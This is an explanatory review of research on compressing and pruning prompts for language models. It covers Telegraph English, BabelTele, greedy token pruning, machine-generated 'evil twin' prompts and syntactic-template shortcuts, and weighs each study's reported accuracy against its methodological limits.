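Telegraph English, which Arbuzov and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces deletion with rewriting. A language model receives a 430-line grammar and rewrites a passage so that each line states one fact. About 40 symbols replace connecting words. An arrow marks a cause, "∧" means "and", and "VS" marks a contrast. Under the grammar, fidelity comes before brevity, and the model may drop only what a reader could infer. The method has no preset compression ratio, so wordy passages shrink a lot and a few dense ones grow.

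One showcase example starts from a sentence about machine learning in medicine, which reports a 27.5% increase in early detection and a fall in false positives of "approximately 12% compared to traditional methods". In Telegraph English the findings become "EARLY-DETECTION+27.5% ∧ FALSE-POSITIVE-12%". Arbuzov and colleagues count 68 tokens before the rewriting and 14 after it, a much larger reduction than their average. The rewriting drops the word "approximately" and the comparison with traditional methods. A reader might guess the comparison but could not know that the 12% was approximate, so the example breaks the grammar's first rule.

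For the main test, o4-mini rewrote 4,081 passages of up to 1,000 words, cutting their tokens by 41.5% on average. GPT-4.1 had written a multiple-choice question about each original passage. A second set of 801 questions tested fine details, with wrong options such as 4.3% where the passage had 4.8%. The questions and options stayed intact. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Questions and model | Full passage | Telegraph English | LLMLingua-2, half the tokens kept |
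|---|---|---|---|
| Main facts, GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Main facts, GPT-4o-mini | 99.1 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| Main facts, GPT-4.1-nano | 98.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Fine details, GPT-4o | 99.6 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Fine details, GPT-4o-mini | 93.8 | 84.3 | 82.0 |

LLMLingua-2, at the same setting that brought exam scores down to 15%, lowered GPT-4.1's score by one point here. These questions are easier and the models differ, but the main reason is probably that a long passage, unlike an exam question, tends to repeat its main facts. Whether words are deleted from the passage or the question seems to matter more than how sophisticated the program is.

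Telegraph English has a small advantage over LLMLingua-2, and the comparison is partly unfair because Telegraph English kept 58.5% of the tokens and LLMLingua-2 kept 50%. The models reading Telegraph English's output therefore had about a sixth more text. On main facts, two of the three gaps are a tenth of a point. On fine details, GPT-4o's 3.2-point gap is probably real, but GPT-4o-mini's 2.3-point gap could be due to chance with 801 questions. LLMLingua-2 did much worse when it kept only a third of the tokens, with GPT-4o-mini losing 21 points on fine details.

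Rewriting a passage can remove details needed to answer a question. One contract allowed "30 calendar days after receipt of written notice", which o4-mini shortened to "30D-AFTER-NOTICE". The question was whether the deadline was in calendar or business days, and the short version no longer gave the answer. With shortened passages, GPT-4.1-nano missed 187 questions on main facts that it had answered correctly with the full passage. Its overall scores imply that about 65 others changed from wrong to right, so some of the 187 errors must be ordinary fluctuation.

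Rewriting also requires a call to a language model for every passage. Arbuzov and colleagues recommend it only for texts that models will read repeatedly, which excludes most prompts that people type.

### Text that only models are meant to read

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, give the rewriter much more freedom. Their standard prompt tells a model that its reader is "another equally intelligent LLM". The rewriter may ignore the grammar of any single language, choose the most compact words from all languages, and use emoji and mathematical symbols, but it must "retain all information & details". Zhu and colleagues call the result BabelTele.

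In one example, a model condensed a long Chinese court judgment about the sale of a flat into a single page of English, Chinese and symbols. The page opens with a list of the parties, in which π stands for the buyer and Δ234 for three of the people she sued. The later phrase "π sued+add Δ234" means that the buyer went to court and added these three to the case.

This text is stranger than any telegraphic prompt. Llama-3-8B's perplexity was about 10 on ten original stories, 11 on ordinary summaries and 177 on the BabelTele versions. Across eight models, perplexity was 14 to 22 times higher on the BabelTele versions than on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered most questions about these stories correctly, while paid student volunteers did clearly worse with the BabelTele versions than with the originals. The comparison with people is weak because it used 30 questions and Gemini had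 written the compressed versions itself. Some students may also have been unable to read every language in the mixture.

The headline result is that BabelTele keeps 99.5% of the meaning in 27.9% of the length. The 99.5% matches the best pairings of writer and reader in a larger experiment, where six models each compressed the texts behind 214 reading questions from the QuALITY dataset and then answered the questions using all six compressed versions. Claude scored 94.4% with texts compressed by GPT-5.4 and 94.9% with the originals, a ratio of 99.5%. The average ratio across all 36 pairings is about 88%.

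The averages for each model show where the loss arises.

| Model | Accuracy on full texts (%) | Average accuracy as reader of all compressed versions (%) | Average accuracy of all readers on this model's versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 94.4 | 82.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 80.8 | 78.0 |
| Kimi | 93.0 | 79.9 | 72.1 |

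Much of the loss seems to happen during the writing, when the model leaves out or garbles details that no reader can recover. Changing which model writes the shorthand moves the average score by 20 points, while changing which model reads it moves the score by only 8. Kimi also scored lowest of all six readers on the texts it had written, whereas each model should read its own shorthand best if the strange form were the main obstacle.

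Five Qwen models lost between 10.8 and 15.0 points on texts that Gemini had compressed, and the bigger models did not lose consistently less. This also suggests that difficulty decoding the text is not the problem, since bigger models should be better at decoding it.

Part of the difference between writers comes from how much text they keep. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text, Gemini more than 95%, and the other models 80–90%. But questions were easier to answer from Gemini's versions than from Qwen's or Kimi's, so some writers must also be better at choosing what to keep.

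Poorly compressed texts also led models to reason at greater length. DeepSeek wrote 473 tokens of reasoning per question with the full texts, 628 with Claude's compressed versions and 2,493 with Kimi's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models use the extra tokens to reconstruct evidence that compression has obscured or removed.

Readable English loses little at moderate lengths, and abandoning it for BabelTele seems worthwhile only under heavy compression. When models condensed long conversations to about 1,370 tokens per query, they answered 62.5% of the questions correctly from BabelTele and 61.1% from a plain English summary of nearly the same length, compared with 64.8% from the full conversations. On meeting transcripts and QuALITY's stories, BabelTele did better than summaries when both were very short. It also beat LLMLingua-2 on the meeting transcripts, even though LLMLingua-2 was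 trained on that collection.

### Syntax and information

A capable model can thus read ungrammatical text if the writer tried to preserve the information. BabelTele resembles ordinary text far less than a question stripped to its nouns and verbs does, yet models still answer most questions from it. Unfamiliar form alone is therefore unlikely to explain why accuracy on arithmetic collapses when a filter leaves only keywords. The missing words must account for much of the drop, along with scoring problems. This argument is not conclusive, because the models that read BabelTele were stronger than some of those in the exam experiments and always received an intact question.

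Both methods replace English syntax with another system that marks who did what to whom, so these results don't show that models can do without syntax. In "π sued+add Δ234", the party who sues comes before the verb and the parties added to the case come after it, as in English. Colons, arrows, brackets and line breaks replace prepositions and conjunctions. Telegraph English has a long, explicit grammar. Models have much more trouble using text that loses this marking altogether. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words of ANLI's sentence pairs, models retained only 2–26% of their above-chance performance.

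People who type fragments are more like these rewriters than like a filter. Someone who writes "summary letter for father, no price" knows what the message is supposed to convey and can keep "for" and "no" because they matter, whereas a rule based on part-of-speech tags deletes both. Experiments with filters may therefore overstate how much people lose by writing telegraphically. They might also understate it, since a hurried writer can forget that the reader doesn't know which letter is meant, while a filter starts from a complete sentence.

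### Who wrote the questions, and what the readers already knew

The test of Telegraph English relied almost entirely on OpenAI models. One rewrote the passages, while GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and the wrong answers and was also one of the models tested as readers. GPT-4.1 scored 100% on the full passages, which suggests that its own questions were easy for it. People might have written questions about details that neither model treated as important, such as whether the 12% was approximate.

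The BabelTele experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because they used existing collections of texts, and the models that compressed the texts had not seen the questions. The main comparison used models from six companies, so the result doesn't depend on habits shared within one model family.

Neither study reports how well the readers did with no text, even though readers may already know the documents or spot the right option by its wording. On the biomedical questions that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages. If something similar happened with Telegraph English, a score of 99% would be much weaker evidence for the shorthand. This is less likely for the questions about fine details, since it is hard to guess whether a figure was 4.8% or 4.3% without the text.

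*You can write in LLMese, but you don't have to* (passo.uno, 2026) avoided the problem in a small July 2026 experiment by using an invented product. A GPT model wrote documentation for the product, VesperGate, which no model could have known beforehand. Models from the same family then condensed the documentation in two ways, as terse bullet points and as labelled one-line rules, and answered eight questions about each version. A page about Kubernetes, a real, widely documented system, served as the comparison.

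| Document and method | Tokens removed (%) | Score out of 5 | Questions with worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, bullet points | 51 | 5.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Kubernetes, one-line rules | 47 | 5.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Kubernetes, LLMLingua-2 | 68 | 3.75 | 6 of 8 |
| VesperGate, bullet points | 34 | 5.0 | 0 of 8 |
| VesperGate, one-line rules | 25 | 5.0 | 0 of 8 |
| VesperGate, LLMLingua-2 | 69 | 3.5 | 5 of 8 |

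Both rewrites of the VesperGate document earned full marks, so prior knowledge can't explain their success there. But the model removed much less from this document than from the Kubernetes page. A possible explanation, which passo.uno raises, is that the model could omit familiar facts about Kubernetes and fill them in later. The documents also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

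Under the VesperGate manual, if an operator sends a "Twine", a kind of signed message, directly to a component called the Lantern, the Lantern must reject it with the error code VG4032. LLMLingua-2 reduced this rule to "operator sends Twine reject VG4032". A reader can no longer tell who rejects what, or that the rule applies only to direct messages. The one-line rewrite kept both the condition, which it started with "IF", and the obligation, which it started with "MUST".

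This doesn't prove that rewriting is better than deletion at the same length, because LLMLingua-2 removed at least twice as much of the VesperGate document as either rewrite did. The test also ran only once, and GPT 5.5 wrote the questions, produced the rewrites, answered the questions and graded the answers. Both rewrites got perfect scores on the eight questions, so the test can't show which was better or whether harder questions would have exposed a loss.

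## Prompts pruned word by word until the output changes

Greedy pruning deletes one token at a time and runs the model again after each deletion, whereas filters and rewriting programs shorten a prompt without checking how the model responds. The pruning program keeps a deletion only if the output stays the same, and it stops when any further deletion would change the output. The result isn't necessarily the shortest prompt that works, because deleting the tokens in another order might have removed more of them.

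In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) pruned unfinished Wikipedia sentences that averaged 39 tokens. Their main model was Pythia-6.9B, which is trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It wrote about eight tokens after each prompt and always picked the most probable next token, so any change in the continuation came from the prompt. Pruning shortened more than 99.5% of the 208 prompts and removed 23.8 tokens on average, or 61%. One prompt ended in "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", which Pythia continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". Pythia wrote the same continuation after pruning removed "the Government for".

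Five other models gave similar results. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the five tuned to follow instructions, the program shortened 92% of the prompts and removed 54% of the tokens.

Pruning prompts this way can't save money, because the program needs the full prompt's output before it can start and then tests every remaining token in each round. Cutting a prompt from 39 tokens to 15 takes nearly 700 runs of the model. The method is useful for measuring how much of a prompt can be removed without changing the model's output.

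### Which words stayed

Pruning most often removed common function words and punctuation marks, such as "the", "of", "a", "for", commas and full stops. People who write telegraphically drop much the same tokens. Pythia's output evidently did not depend on any context the model might have stored at those tokens.

But the tokens typically kept are also mostly function words and punctuation, such as "is", "be", "after", "which", "she", brackets and quotation marks. The only content word in the top ten is "film". The ranking shows that some function words had to stay, but because it favours frequent tokens, it doesn't show that content words were easier to delete. Position explains part of this, because the last token of a prompt was almost never deleted. If a prompt ends in an opening quotation mark, for example, the model needs that mark to predict that a quotation comes next.

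The order of the remaining words mattered too. When Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the pruned prompts, the new continuations shared almost no word sequences with the old ones. Their average BLEU score, which measures this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.03. Pruned prompts are a harsh test of word order, however, because pruning has already removed the words that could go without changing the output. BLEU is also low when a continuation makes the same point in other words.

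### An unchanged continuation is not a solved task

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Summarise the letter for my father but do not mention the price" and would have left out the price anyway. A pruning program could then delete "but do not mention the price" without changing the summary. With another letter, the summary might include the price if those words were missing. Greedy pruning only tests whether words affect one output, so it can remove words that a writer needs for the prompt to work in general.

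Matching an eight-token continuation is also an easy test, because the continuation may depend mainly on the prompt's last few words, whereas the answer to an arithmetic problem depends on numbers throughout the text. The test is too strict in another way, because it counts any rewording of the output as a failure.

Prompts are probably harder to prune than this sample suggests. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues kept a prompt only if a search program could find ten other tokens that produced exactly the same continuation, which favours continuations that are easy to trigger.

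### Evil twins

Those ten-token strings are machine-generated prompts, and they often look like nonsense. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, gave them their nickname. They collected 100 responses to an ordinary prompt $p^*$ and had a program look for another prompt $p$ that made the same responses as probable as possible. The program swapped one token at a time and kept the swaps that helped most. The distance between the two prompts is

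$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\right]$$

where $y$ is a response to the original prompt. The distance is 0 if the model responds to both prompts with the same probabilities.

For "Describe the star formation process", the program found a string that includes the fragments "Produ", "cation of stars" and "efect", at a distance of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the responses, was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. By this measure, the garbled string is closer to the original than a sensible English question is. But the measure compares the exact wording of responses, and a model may well start its answer differently when given a question instead of an instruction.

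Greedy pruning shortened 73% of the ten-token twins made for Pythia-6.9B, removing 2.6 tokens on average. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues think many of the removed tokens were there only because the search had to fill ten places. The last token usually led naturally into the continuation, as it does in ordinary text. Some of the other tokens were keywords that only a related word could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran", and others were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace.

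Melamed and colleagues had concluded that twins depend on nearly all their tokens, because replacing one with a marker for an unknown word usually changed the responses more than it did in a natural prompt. The two findings are compatible, because Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements for each token, and some of these may preserve the output even if the marker does not.

Researchers disagree about whether twins depend on word order more than ordinary prompts do. Melamed and colleagues found that twins depend on it less in Pythia models, about equally in Vicuna and more in Mistral. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023), Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues shuffled machine-generated prompts for judging sentence pairs, and accuracy on one dataset fell from 68.3% to 54.2%. With a human-written prompt, accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 92.7%. That comparison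 is weak because the human-written prompt was three punctuation marks placed around the two sentences, and the model had been trained further with it.

### Worked examples pruned into gibberish

In 2025, researchers began pruning prompts to improve accuracy rather than to preserve the output. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, started with prompts containing one solved example for each possible answer, such as a film review labelled "great" and another labelled "terrible". They deleted tokens only from these examples, not from the new item the model had to classify.

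The simpler program goes through the examples from left to right and deletes each token whose removal keeps accuracy on 200 practice items at 96% or more of the best score so far. A second program, PromptQuine, uses an evolutionary search. It copies the better prompts in a population of pruned prompts, deletes one to four more tokens from each copy, and keeps the best of these copies for the next generation. It tries up to 10,000 versions, and the final score comes from separate test items.

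The table gives average accuracy in percent on six classification tasks, including topics, sentiment and sentence pairs. Promptbreeder is a rival program that searches for better instructions in readable English.

| Model | Full examples | Cut by LLMLingua-2 | Promptbreeder | PromptQuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 50.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma-7B-It | 61.5 | 48.1 | 67.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.6 | 55.7 | 75.8 | 77.5 |
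| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.6 | 61.8 | 78.7 | 81.0 |

PromptQuine deleted about half of the tokens in the examples given to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and accuracy rose by 8 points. Most of the gain seems to come from the search rather than the broken English, since Promptbreeder achieved about four fifths of it with readable instructions. A more cautious pruning program reached 75.3% after deleting only 9% of the tokens, so accuracy could improve without much damage to the grammar. The gain also varied by task. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 86.5% on telling subjective from objective sentences, but hardly changed on sentiment in film reviews.

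LLMLingua-2, which deletes words without testing them on the task, removed 71% of the tokens from prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than PromptQuine did, and accuracy fell by 14 points. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which tokens could be removed from GPT-2's prompts, using the attention each token received and its estimated influence on the answer. Neither method worked as well as deleting tokens and checking the accuracy.

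Although the pruned examples read as gibberish, they probably still showed the model which answers it could give. Pruned prompts usually kept some of the label words, such as "great", and accuracy generally fell when Wang and colleagues deleted the whole answer part of each example.

Small changes in format could matter more than the pruning. On the sentence-pair task, pruned prompts scored between 60.8% and 75.1% depending on which of three layouts they started from, although the layouts differed only in details such as separators and minor wording. When scores vary this much, a program that tries thousands of versions can find a good one for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

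Pruning a worked example raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems from 68.0% to 76.4%, but barely changed the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. On an easier set of problems, all three models improved by 4 to 11 points. The question itself stayed complete throughout, unlike in the exam experiments by Adeyemi and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues pruned one instruction, which told an early version of InstructGPT to work through arithmetic problems carefully. The telegraphic version reads "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". Accuracy was 86.7% with this version, 81.5% with the full instruction, and 17.7% without any such instruction. However, the instruction is general encouragement with no numbers, conditions or exceptions to lose, and the result comes from one model released in 2022.

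### Scrambled text that models can still read

A model can recover some meaning even from text that looks far worse than a telegraphic prompt. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of short passages and inserted exclamation marks. A program then replaced tokens one by one to maximize the probability that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B would translate the string back into the original. One result begins "Each and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do".

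The models then answered ordinary questions about the strings. One set of 100 passages was about invented companies and people, so the models couldn't know the answers beforehand. The other had 100 of the easier GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy in percent. The shuffled version is the program's starting point, with all the words in random order among the exclamation marks.

| Passages and models | Original | Shuffled | After the search |
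|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, two models used in the search | 93 | 48 | 90 |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Arithmetic, two models used in the search | 74 | 16 | 31 |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 88 | 27 | 54 |

Models can evidently answer simple questions about a text without well-formed sentences, but they need such sentences, or some substitute, much more when the answer depends on how several numbers relate. The shuffled passages contained every original word, yet the five other models answered only 27% of the arithmetic problems correctly. The search may have doubled that figure by restoring hints about which words belong together.

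Duan and colleagues also tested prompts that kept only the 70% of tokens that most influenced a model's prediction, in their original order. These prompts are easier for a person to read than the searched strings, but four models solved only 12% to 25% of the arithmetic problems with them, compared with 41% to 75% with the searched strings. Here, losing information did more harm than unfamiliar form. In one problem, Carly has seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The shortened version ends in "one seastar arms", which omits the number 14, so no reader could work out the total. The searched string looks much stranger but still contains 7, 5 and 14.

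Unfamiliar form still lowered accuracy. Mistral and Llama models trained on ordinary GSM8K problems solved 20.6% of a larger set of scrambled ones, while those trained on scrambled problems solved 31.8%. The strings found by the search also keep many of the original words, and Duan and colleagues report much worse results when they excluded those words from it.

### Do these prompts work on other models?

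Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned each model's prompts against that model's own output, and Wang and colleagues pruned their examples separately for each model, so the pruning results are not evidence that a pruned prompt works on a different model. Someone who switches models would have to retest a pruned prompt that worked on the old one.

There is more evidence that machine-generated strings work on models other than the ones used to find them. Duan and colleagues searched for strings with two small models. When GPT-4o was given those strings, it answered 88% of the questions about invented facts and 53% of the arithmetic problems.

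Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made for Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether the responses answered the original prompts. The share with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself. The search for these twins started from readable guesses by GPT-4, and some twins kept whole phrases. One still contains "aerate soil", which is most of what a model needs to work out that the task is to name two ways to aerate soil.

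Results conflict on how well prompts transfer between models of different sizes. In the Pythia family, Melamed and colleagues found that twins made for large models worked well on small ones, but twins made for small models worked less well on large ones. *RLPrompt* (2022) reports the opposite for its own machine-generated prompts, which lost much of their accuracy when moved from large models to small ones. Melamed and colleagues compared the probabilities of responses, however, while *RLPrompt* compared success at a task. A prompt's content may matter more than the size of the model. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier work in which the machine-generated prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order.

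## When sentence structure outweighs meaning

Models can often use text with broken grammar, as the scrambled and pruned prompts showed. Some researchers have tested the opposite by breaking a sentence's meaning while keeping its grammar. If a model still gives the usual answer, it is probably relying on the structure. That would matter to people who delete words from their prompts, because this changes a sentence's structure even when a reader can still tell what it means.

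### Sentence shapes and the Paris questions

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) define a syntactic template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs often in a collection of texts, and they look for sequences of four to eight tags. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same seven tags in the same order, although the only word they share is "a". About 76% of the templates in model-written text also appeared in training data, compared with 35% of those in human text. Models evidently learn templates in training and reuse them when they write.

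Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked whether models also use these shapes when they read. A shape could mislead a model if it occurs mostly with one topic. In symbols, a template $\tau$ is a potential shortcut to a topic $d$ if

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

so that the shape is much more common in sentences on that topic than in the training data as a whole.

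Their example is the question "Where is Paris located?", which consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. They vary it in four ways.

| Version | Question | Shape kept? | Meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
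| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be responding to the question's structure, or it may just associate Paris with France. To separate these explanations, Shaib and colleagues put the same pair of names into a sentence structure that belongs to another topic. A model that relies only on this association should still answer "France".

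### Seventeen kinds of fact, each with its own shape

For the main experiment, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. The statements covered 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and each kind had its own sentence structure. The model had to complete these unfinished statements, whereas the Paris prompts were questions. The wording was deliberately vague so that no single word would reveal the topic. For instance, the statements always described a place and its country as having "a fundamental association".

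The swapped test instead put the place in the sentence for genres, which said that it "evidently shares an established relationship with" something. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The examples are all for countries.

| Version | Example, to be completed with "France" | Own shape | Another kind's shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.92 | 0.51 |
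| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.75 | 0.63 |

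Swapping the sentence structure lowered accuracy on the exact version by 41 points. The 1- and 13-billion-parameter models lost 51 and 54 points, and the models without instruction tuning lost 45 to 57. Neither a larger model nor instruction tuning removed the effect.

Memorising the pairs can't explain these drops, since a model that had only memorised "Paris, France" would give the same answer in any sentence. Memorisation may still contribute, because the 7-billion-parameter model got about half of the answers right when the sentence had the wrong structure.

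A more serious problem is the vague wording of the statements. It indicates only that two things are connected, and Ontario, for example, is connected with Canada, Toronto and the Ottawa River. The model therefore has little except the form of the sentence to identify which fact to supply. In one swapped test, the model had to complete a sentence about Catalonia that ended in "with its corresponding", a form taken from the statements about what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province" and got no credit, because the expected answer was "Spain". But "province" is the better answer to that sentence, and "Spain" would be ungrammatical. In training, the sentence form had shown which fact was wanted, so a model that relied on it was doing what it had learned to do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can learn to treat sentence form as informative, but weak evidence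 that form outweighs meaning when the two conflict.

The antonym version was supposed to create such a conflict, but at least two of its published sentences contain reversals that cancel out. To "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be attached, so "France" remains a reasonable answer. Another sentence attributes to "common ignorance" the view that two things rarely connect, which suggests that they do. The antonym version's score of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the exact version, is therefore less striking than it looks.

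The disfluent version tests the effect of sentence structure more clearly, because it keeps the tags and discards the meaning. If the tags alone had determined the answer, the model should have scored about 0.9, but it scored 0.22. According to the paper's introduction, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and Zewe writes in MIT News that it "might", but the low score suggests that it usually wouldn't.

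The examples suggest that the model may have relied on function words in the antonym sentences. The antonym sentence in the table shares no content words with the exact one, but it has "is", "to", "a" and "with" in the same places. The disfluent sentence keeps only "to". A model that had learned to recognize those words would do well on the antonym sentence and badly on the disfluent one, much as a model can use "never" to spot a contradiction in an inference benchmark. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the odd content words in "purple happiness" may also have hurt the model's performance.

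### Models that nobody trained for the test

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in models with ordinary training. They used FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by inserting texts into a fixed set of instructions. OLMo-2-7B was trained on these examples. It is not known whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick were, so Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama speculative.

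The researchers didn't have access to the model's full training data, so they couldn't tell which instruction went with which text. They therefore tried each text with every instruction for its task, and counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered correctly and cross-domain if it answered wrongly. Then they altered the instructions as before. In the table, accuracy on in-domain combinations comes before each arrow and accuracy on cross-domain ones comes after it. The task in Sentiment140 is to classify a tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and the task in E-SNLI is to identify how two sentences relate.

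| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, disfluent | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.74 |

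The synonym scores fall sharply for three of the four models, but they would probably fall even if no model had linked sentence structure to topic. The cross-domain group contains only combinations that had already failed, and a model that fails on an instruction's original wording will often fail again on a version with synonyms.

The other results don't form a clear pattern. GPT-4o did twice as well on E-SNLI with nonsense instructions as with synonyms, which wouldn't be expected whether it relied on sentence structure or on meaning. The scoring may explain this, because the program searched each response for the right label, so a reply that listed all three labels without choosing one could count as correct. On a summarization task, GPT-4o's accuracy with antonym instructions fell from 0.63 to 0.25 between the two groups, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.47 to 0.70. Some of this variation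 is probably chance. Llama's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the test used very few items.

Llama's scores on E-SNLI were nearly the same in both groups. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised the answers. The model could also have inferred the task from the two sentences and the labels, which would make the wording of the instruction matter less.

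Three published responses from GPT-4o-mini are more informative than the averages. The antonym instructions asked, for example, "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and listed the three labels. Each time, the model gave its reading of the tweet's attitude, as if "not" were missing, and two of the three answers matched the tweet's label. A person might also assume such an odd question was a mistake, and three responses are very few. Still, they suggest that the model may ignore "not" when the rest of the prompt looks like a familiar task.

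### A habit learned from real training data

A model can learn to link a topic to a sentence shape from a small part of its training data, even though real training data never ties each topic to a single shape as the Wikipedia experiment did. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an instruction-following model with publicly released training data. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 training examples correct a false belief about an invention, with questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After training, Tülu 3 also rejected true claims in this form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

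Murray and colleagues then trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models denied fewer true inventions when the training data contained fewer corrections, or when it also included true inventions in the same form. This is better evidence than a comparison of accuracy scores because changing the data changed the models' behavior. The trigger still combines sentence structure and topic, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

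Format can have a similar effect. Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, was hardly affected, so the new format had not made the questions inherently harder.

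Grammar does not explain every case of this kind, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never to "2+5=7?". It also always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The last two questions have the same sequence of tags, so a syntactic template can't be the trigger, and Murray and colleagues see no clear pattern in the syntax or formatting. The case also shows that removing a function word can improve an answer.

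### Structure also carries meaning

A model that relies on sentence structure may be using it to work out meaning, not as a shortcut. Lupyan and colleagues replaced content words with invented ones and asked models to translate the result into ordinary English. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives an example in which "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". These inputs are roughly the reverse of a telegraphic prompt, since they keep the function words, word endings, punctuation and word order.

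A model has to guess at much of a single sentence like this, but longer passages narrow down the possibilities. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, gave 150 passages of about 557 tokens each to GPT-5.1. Its translations had an average similarity to the originals of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for a random other passage of the same genre. When invented words also replaced the auxiliary verbs and prepositions, similarity fell to 0.50, so these words accounted for more than half of the model's advantage over the baseline. Removing most of the punctuation lowered similarity only to 0.56. Lupyan and Yang report that only reasoning models do this task well.

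The model best translated famous books in its training data, but it could also translate texts that weren't in that data. In nine pairs of passages on matching topics, the average score was 0.69 for texts from the training data and 0.61 for new ones, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

These results bear on whether language systems need syntax, because they show how much a model can learn from syntax when it has little other information. Telegraphic prompts usually provide more than that. In "Paris located which country", for example, the content words make the task obvious. Structure should matter more when the content words are unfamiliar, as in the invented product manual where a shortened rule no longer showed whether the operator or the Lantern had to reject a message.

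Meaning can also override structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The sentences come in pairs with the same structure, one describing something plausible, such as doctors prescribing, and the other something odd, such as doctors delivering mail. If the models relied only on structure, they would do equally well on both, but they did not. They seem to use whichever cue their training has made more useful.

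### A prediction for stripped prompts

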